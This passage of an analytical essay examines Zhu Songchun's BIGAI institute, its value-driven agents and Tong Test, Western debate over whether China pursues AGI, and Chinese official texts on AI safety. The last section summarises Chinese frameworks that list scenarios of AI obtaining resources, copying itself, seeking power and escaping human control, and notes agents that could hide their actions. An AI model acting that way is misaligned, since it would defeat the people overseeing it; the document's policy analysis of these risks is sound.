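Suppose a household robot with no instructions enters a kitchen where a full cup stands one centimetre from the edge of the table. Its profile prioritizes safety and usefulness, so it selects those two values, then the skills of seeing and moving its arm. Its scene graph records that the cup is on the table, holds coffee and is close to the edge. The robot then simulates possible future scenes and scores them. He and colleagues treat the value of a scene as an unknown function that the agent learns from experience, so the numbers below are invented. They give safety a weight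 of 0.7 and usefulness a weight of 0.3.

| Future scene | Safety | Usefulness | Weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cup stays where it is | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| The cup is in the middle of the table | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| The cup is in the bin | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |

The robot moves the cup to the middle of the table without being assigned that task, but somebody chose its weights or the process by which it learned them. If the weight on safety were above 0.9, the robot would choose the bin instead. Designers who adopt this architecture no longer have to list every task in advance, but they have to get the values right, because a small mistake in the values can lead the robot to pursue a task that nobody wanted.

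It is also hard to say what the framework rules out. He and colleagues present supervised learning and reinforcement learning as special cases of it and allow a neural network to serve as nearly every component. A language model with a camera, a robot arm and a written list of priorities would fit the description fairly well. The framework is therefore better seen as a vocabulary for describing agents than as a design that competes with language models.

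### Values that grow

In the theory, V changes as the agent learns. The agent starts with an individual's needs, such as food and safety (V0). Once it has met them, it adds values that concern other people, such as reputation and etiquette (V+), and finally the values of a group or society (V++). The examples He and colleagues give for the last level are democracy, civilization and the rule of law, all of which are also on the Party's official list of core socialist values. The profile θ can also encode a culture, for instance by making an agent more individualist or collectivist.

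He and colleagues call the question of where changes in an agent's values end the "stopping problem", by analogy with the question in computer science of whether a program will ever halt. In their example, a monkey may stop learning because its abilities limit it (it can't fly, however useful that would be), or because it sees no point in learning more once it can feed itself.

They then treat C, U and V together as a list of numbers z that changes over time. In their simplest case the rule is dz/dt = Az, where A is a fixed symmetric matrix, and they show that the system settles down if all the eigenvalues of A are negative. With a single number and A = −0.5, for example, z loses about 39 percent of its size in each unit of time. The result is correct but reveals little about minds, because such a system can settle only at zero, which would mean an agent with no skills and no values rather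 than a mature one. In a later case the system always moves in the direction that lowers an "energy" F, and they prove that F keeps falling, which is equally true of a marble rolling down the side of a bowl. The proofs don't establish what an agent's F would be or whether its lowest point would be good for people, which are the hard questions.

At a 2023 panel on AI safety, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asked how people could keep such agents in check. According to BIGAI, Zhu replied that developers can confine an agent to a "cage" and loosen the limits on its capabilities and values step by step as it proves safe. He added that people can control an agent better if its cognitive architecture is explicit. This is an advantage over a system with no visible parts, because an engineer could see which values the robot had selected before it moved the cup. But if a neural network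 selects the values, the engineer still won't know why it selected them.

### The Tong Test

The institute's test takes its name from tōng (通), the first character of the Chinese word for "general". In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) propose to examine agents through "dynamic embodied physical and social interactions". This means testing them in a simulated 3D world where the agent has a body, objects obey physics, and people can join through virtual-reality headsets.

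Peng and colleagues define a task as a pair, T = (φ_initial, φ_target). Each φ is a set of situations that share certain features and may differ in everything else. For the cup, the relevant feature is its distance from the edge. The initial set contains every kitchen where that distance is one centimetre, and the target set contains every kitchen where it is, say, 20 centimetres. The platform can generate endless new tasks by sampling different starting and target situations, and it makes new scenes for each test so that an agent can't memorise them.

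The test gives an agent six scores, one for each of five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) and one for values. Each ability has five levels, which draw partly on the milestones of infant development. Values also have five levels, from survival needs to the good of the group. Cleaning a table, for instance, might require level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in movement and reasoning.

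The Tong Test differs from a question-answering benchmark mainly in that the agent must find the problem itself. A written question about a cup near the edge of a table already identifies the object that matters. In the Tong Test, nobody mentions the cup, and the examiners watch whether the agent does anything about it. Other scenes contain a crying baby on the floor, a hundred-dollar bill beside spilled coffee, or a small child who asks for sharp scissors. A model that can write an excellent paragraph about each scene might still walk past the baby or hand over the scissors when controlling a robot.

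This is a good idea for a test, but a robot's behaviour is weak evidence of its values. A robot that has practised on a thousand cups may move the next one out of habit. A better test would include a cup that somebody had put at the edge on purpose, to catch a drip, and check whether the robot left it alone. The platform also supplies built-in models for any ability an agent lacks, so part of the agent's score may come from those models.

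Peng and colleagues also argue that a general system must handle infinitely many tasks, because if 100 tasks are not enough to count as general, 101 can't be either. This is the paradox of the heap, and the same reasoning would imply that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. They concede that any actual test has to use a finite sample of tasks.

Their paper is a proposal and reports no scores for any agent. Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, said in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* that such environments are useful for work in progress but are not "definitive measurement devices", because general intelligence is not a precise quantity like temperature.

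### Tong Tong

Tong Tong looks three or four years old and lives in a simulated home. CGTN (2024) reported that Zhu presented her as the world's first AGI "child" during the annual political meetings in Beijing in March 2024. In his 2025 conference abstract, Zhu calls her "self-conscious" and writes that her plans come from her own desires and goals. He also reports that her intelligence, as measured by the Tong Test, matches that of a child of three or four.

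That last claim needs more support. The institute built the agent, designed the test and ran it. A three-year-old can learn a new word from hearing it once, follow a story, lie, and find things in an unfamiliar house. Matching a child on a chosen list of simulated tasks is a much smaller achievement than having this range of abilities. The *Science* feature isn't independent support, because it ends with a note that BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence supported it. There seems to be no published study in which an outside laboratory tested Tong Tong on tasks that the laboratory designed.

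In August 2026 the institute showed a robot version of Tong Tong, called Tong Xiaoyu, at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. *“通小宇”“通像”亮相* (Han Yangmei, 2026) describes the robot presenting a set of slides and turning the pages itself. Visitors could interrupt with questions, which it answered before going back to where it had stopped. The developers told Han that they had moved Tong Tong's complete cognitive architecture from the simulation into the robot, rather than just connecting separate programs for speech, vision and movement.

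If that is accurate, the engineering is useful, because many systems that work in simulation fail in a real room. But the demonstration was a poor test of the theory, because a language model can keep its place in a talk while answering questions, and people had assigned the task of presenting the slides. A better test would have been to leave a cup on the edge of the lectern and see whether the system moved it without being asked.

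### Robots that learn a person's priorities

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, which Zhu's team published in *Science Robotics* in 2022, addresses the case where an agent with its own values has to serve someone else's. BIGAI summarises the result as a framework that lets robots understand human values in real time and complete complex joint tasks with people.

The experiment was a computer game in which a volunteer commanded three robot scouts. The team had to find a safe route across an unknown map with hidden bombs while weighing other goals, such as saving time, exploring the area and collecting resources. Only the commander knew how much each goal mattered. The robots proposed moves and explained them, the commander accepted or rejected the proposals, and the robots revised their estimate of the commander's priorities.

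Probability theory shows roughly how a rejection teaches the robots something. Suppose they think it equally likely that the commander cares most about speed or most about exploration, and they propose a fast route. A commander who wants speed would reject it 10 percent of the time, and one who wants exploration 70 percent. If the commander rejects it, the chance that exploration is the priority rises to

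0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875

In its full model, the team also assumed that the commander chooses feedback to be informative, as a good teacher would. The model also predicted which explanations would help the commander follow the robots' reasoning.

The researchers concluded that people and robots can reach this kind of understanding during a task. The result is solid, but the problem was limited. "Values" meant the relative importance of a few goals that the designers had listed, and the robots had no interests that could conflict with the commander's. Tong Tong, however, is supposed to have desires, and the experiment didn't test what happens when an agent understands a person's priorities but prefers its own.

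### AGI as "two bombs, one satellite"

Zhu is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets each March alongside the national legislature. On 4 March 2023, when a new session opened, he proposed that China treat AGI as the present-day equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite" (两弹一星), the Mao-era programme that gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* translates the main passages.

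Zhu argued that AGI will be the "strategic high ground" of technological competition for the next ten to twenty years, with an influence like that of the atomic bomb. He said it would disrupt military affairs, industry, social governance and "cognitive confrontation", the contest over what people think. He also said the United States was pulling ahead, with Microsoft about to invest another 10 billion dollars in OpenAI. He concluded that China needs a national plan, with research, industry and funding under domestic control, and that if it builds a truly general agent first, it will hold the "ace in the hole".

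The comparison is more useful as a claim about AGI's importance than as a plan for building it. When China began its bomb project in the 1950s, everyone knew that a bomb was possible, and an explosion would prove success. Nobody has yet shown that Zhu's kind of agent can work, and there is no agreed standard for what would count as building one. The state also had to build the bomb because no company would, whereas Chinese companies now spend heavily on AI for commercial reasons. Zhu's urgency came partly from ChatGPT, which he said had made AGI seem within reach to the public, although he considers language models the wrong route. The institute he directs would also benefit from the plan.

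Proposals to the conference are advisory, and delegates submit thousands of them. The Politburo called for attention to general AI the following month, but it was responding to the same excitement about ChatGPT, and no public evidence shows that Zhu's proposal influenced it. Zhu has continued to make his case. In March 2024 he told reporters that the race was of "paramount importance to our nation" and that training talent was the key to winning it, according to Global Times. In January 2025, in the speech that Yuan reported, he described the race as both a technological contest and a struggle to control the narrative.

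### Military links

There is little evidence that BIGAI works for the PLA. Zhu named military affairs among the fields that AGI would disrupt, but many civilians make the same forecast. In its summary, CSET raises general concerns about national security but names no military partner or project. Peng and colleagues acknowledge funding from the National Key Research and Development Program, a civilian fund. The scout game has a military setting, with a commander and hidden bombs, but it tested how robots learn priorities and would have worked as well with a rescue team.

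The best-documented military funding in Zhu's career is American. At UCLA he led two Multidisciplinary University Research Initiatives, part of a US Department of Defense programme for basic research. This shows that armed forces are interested in his subject, and that they can fund work on vision and common sense that is far removed from any weapon.

A robot that notices problems it was not assigned could be useful in a supply depot or a collapsed building, and the Chinese state could presumably ask a laboratory it funds for help. The institute could therefore have a military link that is not known, but without evidence of one there is no basis for describing it as a military project.

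### The missing comparison

The main objection to Zhu's approach is that it has not matched models built by scaling on tests that both sides accept. Anyone can try the leading language models and check their scores, but Tong Tong has no comparable record.

The institute replies that the usual tests measure the wrong thing. Peng and colleagues argue that a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks rewards systems that solve those tasks, and that adding more tasks doesn't change this. Zhu also rejects the industry's priorities more broadly. In July 2026 he returned to Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference after almost seven years away, an absence that Tencent Technology treated as a statement. He warned Chinese companies there against being led astray by "Musk faith" (马斯克信仰). In his long speech of the same month, he again called for independent thought. He may be right that China gains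 little by copying Silicon Valley. That would be a reason to try another method, but it wouldn't show that the institute's method works.

The reply about benchmarks is fair but incomplete. It also means the institute must do better on the kind of test it prefers, where it has made some progress. *TongSIM* (December 2025) introduced an open simulator with 115 indoor scenes and large outdoor city areas. Its five groups of tests cover finding one's way alone, cooperating with other agents, moving politely among people, and basic and advanced housework. Agents using reinforcement learning or language models that process images did well on particular tasks but were weak at long plans, complex spatial reasoning and social norms.

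Zhu's theory predicts those weaknesses, so the result gives it some support. The support would be much stronger if a value-driven agent had succeeded where the others failed, on scenes new to both. The result will also date quickly, because the language models of late 2025 are already several generations old. The simulator is open to everyone, so another laboratory could run the comparison with current models if BIGAI released Tong Tong's architecture.

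## Western claims that China pursues general AI by its own routes

Several researchers in Washington see the institute BIGAI as one part of a national effort to reach general AI by routes that American companies have neglected. If they are right, analysts who only count chips and compare chatbots could miss much of China's progress.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. The Chinese state has named general AI as a goal in its plans.
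2. Chinese scientists work toward it through brain science, cognitive architectures and robots, as well as through language models.
3. The state funds this work because it wants general AI.
4. So China has a deliberate programme that could succeed even if language models turn out to be a dead end.

The claim that China pursues general AI by its own routes is separate from the claim that it is racing to build AGI before the United States does, though the two are easily confused. A government can fund several routes for decades without racing anyone. Most critics deny that there is a race, and much of what they say is compatible with China having a slow and varied programme.

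### How CSET counted papers

William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources, and Huey-Meei Chang have made this argument most fully in a series of studies for CSET. For their 2022 survey, Hannas and colleagues chose organisations by their standing, achievements, publications and stated aims. This method is better at finding laboratories that talk about general AI than at showing what their scientists work on.

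In *China's Cognitive AI Research* (CSET, 2023), Hannas, Chang and two co-authors listed twelve topics that they considered bottlenecks to general AI, including memory, common-sense reasoning, self-awareness, spiking chips and robots that learn from their surroundings. They then searched the scientific literature for papers from 2018 to 2022 by scientists at Chinese institutions, excluding pure neuroscience.

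The team scored each paper and looked up its authors' other work if it earned at least three points. A paper earned two points if the team's specialist judged it significant, and one point each for a good journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. Further searches by well-known names, funding codes and recent AI conferences brought the collection to 850 papers.

All twelve topics had papers, and another 61 papers discussed AGI without addressing a particular problem. More than 2,000 people wrote or co-wrote the papers. Peking University led with 153 papers, followed by the Institute of Automation (152), Tsinghua (139) and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (104). BIGAI was further down the list with 39.

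The team's estimate that these five Beijing institutions account for 70 percent of the collection is too high. The team added the five totals to get 587 and divided by 850, which counts a paper twice if it has authors at both BIGAI and Peking University. Such papers are probably common, because the two institutions share senior staff.

The team concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI are genuine. CSET's one-page summary of the study goes further and says that China is moving toward broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy".

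### What the counts can show

The 850 papers are good evidence that many capable Chinese scientists work on these topics, but weak evidence of why they do. Someone who teaches a network to learn from five examples may want to build a general intelligence, or may want a factory camera that quickly learns to spot a new defect. The team included papers that were "brain-inspired in a de facto sense", which covers a lot of ordinary machine learning.

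There is also no comparison with other countries. American, British and Japanese scientists publish on memory, reasoning and robots too, and nobody applied the same search to them. Suppose that a country with a deliberate general-AI programme would have a 95 percent chance of producing a collection like this, and that a country with a large AI research community but no such programme would have a 90 percent chance. An analyst who began by thinking a programme 30 percent likely should then move to

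0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

which is hardly a move at all. The 90 percent is a guess, but it would have to be far lower for the papers to say much about intent.

The 850 papers in the collection also can't show what share of Chinese AI research aims at general AI, because the team left out thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, face recognition and similar uses. This was reasonable, since the team wanted to check whether the advanced research existed. The team acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce its expert judgements about which papers to keep.

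The scoring is also a problem for the premise about state funding. Papers earned a point for national funding, and the team used high-scoring papers to find more work by the same authors, which biased the collection toward scientists the state already supports.

Grant calls and official designations are more useful here because the funder states in them what it wants. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation asked for research on humanlike cognitive learning and on agents that learn for themselves in complex physical environments, which comes fairly close to general AI without naming it. In October 2022 BIGAI began hosting China's only national key laboratory of general AI, so the state supports at least one laboratory expressly for this purpose. These examples don't show that it supports all 370 Chinese institutions in the collection for the same purpose.

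China pursues alternative routes to general AI, but they are the smaller part of its work. In their 2022 survey, Hannas and colleagues wrote that approaches based on big data and heavy computing get most of the resources and attention in China, as they do elsewhere.

### Robots and a city as routes to AGI

CSET's later work focuses on embodiment. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that Chinese scientists and officials see robots and other systems that act on their surroundings as a path to AGI, and perhaps the main one. An October 2024 guide from China's National Library of Standards grades embodied systems in stages, the last of which, G5, is AGI. Wu Zhaohui, a former vice minister of science, has said that China should explore AGI in several ways and that systems more advanced than ChatGPT will have bodies.

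Hannas and colleagues again counted papers and found that publications on embodied AI rose from 2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Between January 2022 and September 2025, Tsinghua published 43 and Peking University 26. The top twelve institutions together published at most 199, which is few for nearly four years of research on a supposed national priority. Either the search was narrow or the academic field was still young.

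Most of the official plans that Western analysts list read like industrial policy. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for some 10,000 robots and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan. MERICS, a German research institute on China, writes that policymakers see embodied AI as a source of growth, economic and military power, and "(possibly)" AGI.

Embodied AI in China is also much less of an alternative to language models than the argument requires, because most of the robots would stop progressing too if language models did. One of CSET's own examples is a humanoid robot for convention centres and malls that runs on whichever language model its owner chooses. The industry ministry's 2023 guidelines called for robot "brains" based on large AI models. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes first building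 a brain that has language and understands images, then giving it hands and feet and letting it learn from what happens.

Hannas and colleagues concede that giving AI a body won't automatically produce AGI, and that it is hard to tell how much of the research will only lead to better robots. They also argue that Chinese leaders see no conflict between useful products and general AI, so evidence of one doesn't count against the other. This is fair, but it makes the claim that China is pursuing AGI very hard to refute. If a subsidy for warehouse robots counts as a step toward AGI, almost no industrial policy could be evidence that a government isn't pursuing it.

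Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) call Wuhan China's "alternative springboard" to AGI in *Wuhan's AI Development*. According to the report's executive summary, state-funded institutes place AI in real surroundings, give it values the Party has set in advance, and let it learn as it goes. Wuhan is also the starting point for a "large social simulator", which its backers intend to use to achieve AGI and to improve production and social life.

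A city simulator could help with traffic or surveillance without being intelligent. The evidence from Wuhan is also not entirely independent, since Zhu Songchun is chief scientist of the institute that Peking University and the city government set up there in 2022. Much of the case for a national programme depends on evidence connected to Zhu.

### Johnson's reading of the plans

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, relies more on policy documents than on research. In October 2025 he called AGI "a top-priority project" of the Party's technology planners. In his view, Beijing's strategy combines breakthroughs in general models with the spread of AI through the economy, and each supports the other. Wide use brings growth and legitimacy, and breakthroughs give China a general intelligence that no foreign government can cut off.

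The table lists the main texts in the dispute and where they use 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

| Text | Use of the phrase | Context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National AI plan, July 2017 | Once | Mathematical models and theory |
| Politburo session on AI, October 2018 | None | Bold basic research |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | One sentence | Economic policy, soon after ChatGPT |
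| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | In the title | Computing power, data, large models, robots, brain-inspired systems |
| Anhui province plan, 2023–2025 | In the title | A contest, with subsidies for projects that settle in the province |
| Shanghai notice, April 2025 | In the title | Five subfields, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence |
| Politburo session on AI, April 2025 | None | Basic theory, Chinese chips and software, wide use |
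| "AI+" opinions, August 2025 | None | Adoption across the economy |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | One clause | "Explore development paths" |

Cities and provinces use the phrase "general AI" freely, but the national leadership rarely does. One would expect the opposite if AGI were a top priority in Beijing and local officials were just carrying it out. Local governments compete to attract companies, and a fashionable label helps. More than 300 teams entered the Anhui contest, and Inner Mongolia, which hosts large data centres, held a "general AI" competition for over 120 enterprises.

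The local pilots are still Johnson's best evidence. In its 2023 measures, Beijing promised to explore new paths to general AI (通用人工智能) through embodied and brain-inspired systems, which is hard to read as a subsidy for ordinary chatbots. The Shanghai notice is similar.

At the national level, Johnson infers a goal that the texts don't state. He writes that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and calls the April 2025 session a "tacit endorsement". In June 2025 the industry ministry used the term "general large models" (通用大模型) to distinguish models that serve many industries from models that serve one. Johnson takes the ministry's use of the term as a sign that AGI had entered the core of industrial strategy.

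Johnson also contradicts himself on the history. He describes AGI as moving from an implicit aim to an explicit one and says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the Chinese phrase, but he quotes the phrase from the 2017 plan. Since the phrase was already in that plan, its later appearances don't by themselves show that Beijing's ambitions grew.

The AI+ opinions fit his reading worst. He argues that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", but the benchmarks are adoption rates for smart devices and AI agents, above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. Because these benchmarks measure how many people and firms use AI, not how capable it is, a country could meet them with the models it already has. Professor Gong Ke pointed out on a 2026 Davos panel, covered in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+"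 Policy*, that the document doesn't mention AGI. Gong added that the government understands AGI's importance but chose to emphasise wide use.

Johnson is right that the two pillars are compatible. In April 2025 Xi asked for advances in basic theory as well as applications, so "adoption only" poorly describes Chinese policy. But a state can want frontier research without aiming for human-level AI.

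### What the 2017 plan was for

CSET and Johnson both trace the supposed programme to the State Council's 2017 plan. In its 2023 study, CSET says the plan names general AI as a key to dominating world AI and gaining a first-mover advantage. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan's second sentence says the State Council wants that advantage "in the development of AI", without mentioning general AI. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues explained the advantage as an ever-widening lead, because AI could produce better versions of itself. That idea does not appear in the plan's sentence, where a first-mover advantage could just as well mean patents, standards and market share.

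The plan better supports the claim about several routes. Its goals for 2030 include major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, and a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The plan came out a year before OpenAI released its first GPT model, and the State Council evidently wanted to back many kinds of AI before anyone knew which would work.

Whether the plans name AGI as a goal depends on how the Chinese phrase is translated, and Hannas and Chang have been inconsistent about this. In 2022 they rejected the usual link between the phrase and human-level intelligence. In a later interview with Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, they said that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably and that "both sides are talking the same endgame". On the 2022 reading, the plans show only that the state wants broadly capable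 AI, as nearly every government now does. On the later reading, they would name AGI as a goal, which is much more striking, but the phrase appears too rarely in the national texts to tell whether that reading holds for each document.

### The case against a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing toward AGI. They find no Manhattan-style project and no national target. They say China's leaders want AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports, and most influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent. These advisers see current models as a promising step toward AGI that probably won't be enough to reach it.

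Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke name none of the advisers, so the claim is hard to check. But it fits CSET's account fairly well, because officials who think language models are insufficient have a reason to fund brain science and robots. Trivium China similarly read the word "explore" in the 2026 Five-Year Plan as a sign that Beijing isn't convinced that scaling is the only route.

They add that American companies use fear of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on another paper, traces how technology executives spread the idea. The companies' self-interest is a good reason to be suspicious of the race story, but the story could still be true.

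Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, observes in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba talk constantly about AGI, while Chinese policymakers hardly mention it. He suggests that officials are unsure how fast AI will advance, see it as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and don't expect the winner to take everything. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued at a January 2026 meeting in Beijing that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes improve on it.

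Chan supports the weaker reading of 通用人工智能 with a 2023 *People's Daily* article that followed the Politburo's mention of the phrase. As he says, the article contrasts general AI with specialised AI, but the passage he quotes also calls general AI "strong AI" and says that it can generalise as a person does. That comparison with human ability favours the stronger reading. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, uses the same article for the sceptic's side but leaves that part out. The *People's Daily* writer seems to have meant something between the two readings, a flexible system that handles text, images and speech and copes with new tasks, with no suggestion that it would transform the world.

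In February 2025 Gao Wen, who has briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was moving from its weak form to its strong form and was a commanding height in competition between great powers. Gao is one of the ten most prolific authors in CSET's collection. His article means the believer in ChinaTalk's debate also has a good counterexample, but ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case on government policy.

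### Chan's tests for a hidden race

Chan also asks how outsiders would know if Beijing were racing in secret. He doubts that it is hiding the goal, since it lets company founders discuss AGI in public, and he proposes three things to watch:

- **Imported chips.** A government in a hurry would buy as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could. Beijing has limited imports to protect its own chipmakers.
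- **Central control of computing.** It would take over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. There was no sign of this in February 2026.
- **Open models.** It would tell companies to keep their best models secret. Beijing was promoting open release.

These tests are sensible for detecting a rapid push towards general AI but poor for detecting a long programme, because a government that expected general AI in 2040 would also put domestic chips first and let companies share their work in the meantime.

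The evidence on open models has since become less clear. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese laboratory leaders felt no pressure to close their models, even as the press reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Those reports deserve attention by Chan's standard, but considering a restriction is far from ordering a stop to publishing.

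### What the computing gap implies

Chan (2026) testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that Alibaba planned to invest about 53 billion dollars in AI over three years, or roughly 18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined 650 billion in 2026, an average of 163 billion each, which is about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure.

State money has not filled the gap. ChinaTalk describes an industry ministry funding round that listed AGI as a focus, alongside the metaverse, and called for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors. The largest American clusters had about a hundred times as many. The Bank of China's January 2025 support plan is far larger, at a trillion yuan over five years, but it also covers robots, biomanufacturing and new materials.

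Export controls explain much, but not all, of the difference. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough by count for ten clusters of 100,000. Companies and local governments spread them over many small centres, and a lot of them stood idle. A government committed to reaching AGI by scaling language models would probably have tried to concentrate those chips.

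The gap is good evidence against a state-led sprint along the American route, but much weaker evidence against the routes that interest CSET. Some of those routes need far fewer processors and become more attractive when chips are scarce. Chan attributes Chinese laboratories' emphasis on efficiency largely to the same shortage, so both sides can cite it.

China does have what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program" for semiconductors. Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories, equipment makers get government support, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the lithography machine that Western governments won't let China buy. In the 2026 Five-Year Plan, the leadership calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve self-reliance in technologies such as chips, but for general AI it uses the verb "explore". AGI requires chips, but because cars, phones and missiles need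 them too, the chip program isn't clear evidence that China is pursuing AGI.

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), which examined all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, concludes that Beijing is open to many kinds of AI but still focuses mainly on near-term uses. This seems the best description of the civilian evidence. China funds a broad portfolio, and some of the scientists it funds, most clearly at BIGAI, are trying to build general AI. Nobody has shown that general AI has a budget, a schedule or someone in charge at the national level, all of which the word "programme" suggests.

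### The military blind spot

All of this evidence is civilian. When Hannas and his co-authors assembled the 850 papers, they left out many others on military applications because the technology was old. They also warn that countries don't publish their strategic research. In their study of embodied AI, they identify two universities with ties to the PLA, Beihang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, which had 16 and 13 papers, but they don't say what those papers were about. Wang Feiyue, one of the ten most prolific authors in the 2023 collection, holds a senior post at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology as well as at the Institute of Automation, but this connection doesn't show what the PLA wants from the research.

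The critics say even less about the armed forces. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke discuss economic plans, regulation and open models, but not the PLA. Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence, but he bases his account of Chinese goals on civilian policy. His three tests cover imported chips, commercial data centres and published models, so they would not reveal a project inside a military academy.

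Civilian results could reach the PLA even if the military had not asked for them. In its 2017 plan, the State Council called for two-way transfer of technology between civilian and military users and for AI to strengthen national defence. A general AI built for factories would therefore also be available to the PLA.

How easily a secret project could be hidden depends on its method. Liang Wenfeng estimated that matching the largest foreign models would take some 50,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. A cluster of that size would draw roughly 100 megawatts, and its buildings, power lines and chip purchases would be hard to hide from satellites and suppliers. A team of 200 people working on neuromorphic chips or a cognitive architecture could fit into an ordinary office block. The lack of visible signs is therefore fairly strong evidence against a secret Chinese effort to scale language models, but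 almost no evidence against a small military project using the routes that CSET describes.

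## Party and state texts on advanced AI as power and as danger

Since 2024, regulators, a minister, Party journals and Xi Jinping have all written or spoken about keeping AI safe or under control, and some of them describe machines that entirely escape human control. Most of them still support rapid AI development in China. Analysts who look for an AGI programme in Chinese plans seldom discuss these fears.

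| Date | Text and issuer | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | First AI Safety Governance Framework, from a national standards committee | Joint work on AI safety by governments, companies and researchers |
| September 2025 | Second version, from the internet regulator | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a principle |
| After September 2025 | Expert commentary on the regulator's website | The same principle, with its purpose explained |
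| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai | Innovation, attention to risk, and global governance |
| September 2026 | Essay by Chen Yixin, Minister of State Security | Stronger AI security across the board |
| November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | A flexible, many-layered system of global governance |

Xi's statements are the most authoritative. The frameworks are guidance, not law. A signed article in *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal, shows what the Party is willing to publish, but it doesn't commit the government to a policy.

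### From a remote possibility to "signs"

SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) records that the standards committee released the first framework on 9 September 2024 to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework says only that loss of control cannot be ruled out, since a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control.

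Self-awareness is an odd item on that list, because resources help with almost any goal, and even a machine with no inner experience could have reason to gather them.

Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, describes the second framework as the joint work of government, research organisations and leading companies. Its drafters added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. This matters because regulators can test each model and learn from its failures before the next one arrives if AI improves gradually, but after a leap, tests of the old model reveal little about the new one. The official commentary went further, saying the new principle was meant to guard against a loss of control that threatens human survival and development, and mentioning a scenario of AI "breaking loose".

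A third version may already exist. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?*, quotes a ChatGPT answer that dates it to 14 September 2026 and describes it as focused on agents and robots, but a chatbot's answer is weak evidence.

Xi's statement of July 2026 is broader and vaguer. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and called for attention to risks within the technology and risks from its use. He also asked how people should live with machines that begin to think. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) opens its account of Chinese policy with that question. These remarks do not commit him to the view that AI could develop its own aims. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of 失控 ("loss of control") for AI in Chinese writing. It uses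 the word in two senses. In the first, a thing stops working as its rules or its users require, and in the second, people lose the ability to manage it. A delivery robot that ignores a stop button fits the first sense, and a superintelligence could fit both.

Chinese rules so far mostly treat AI as a product. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" among the risks, alongside poisoned data and software flaws. Developers must improve how they detect, block and recover from an agent's bad behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. These are sensible product safety rules, but they would do little about a system that could hide its actions.

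Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September departs from the trend towards starker warnings. As Catherine Thorbecke points out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the minister never mentions human extinction. Chen's first concern is that deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability, and the second is cyberattacks that harvest sensitive data. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. The danger here is an AI that does exactly what a foreign user wants. That emphasis is unsurprising from the head of an intelligence service, and it shows that when Chinese officials talk about "AI security", they often don't mean the risk of losing control of AI.

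### The *Qiushi* article and 智能爆发

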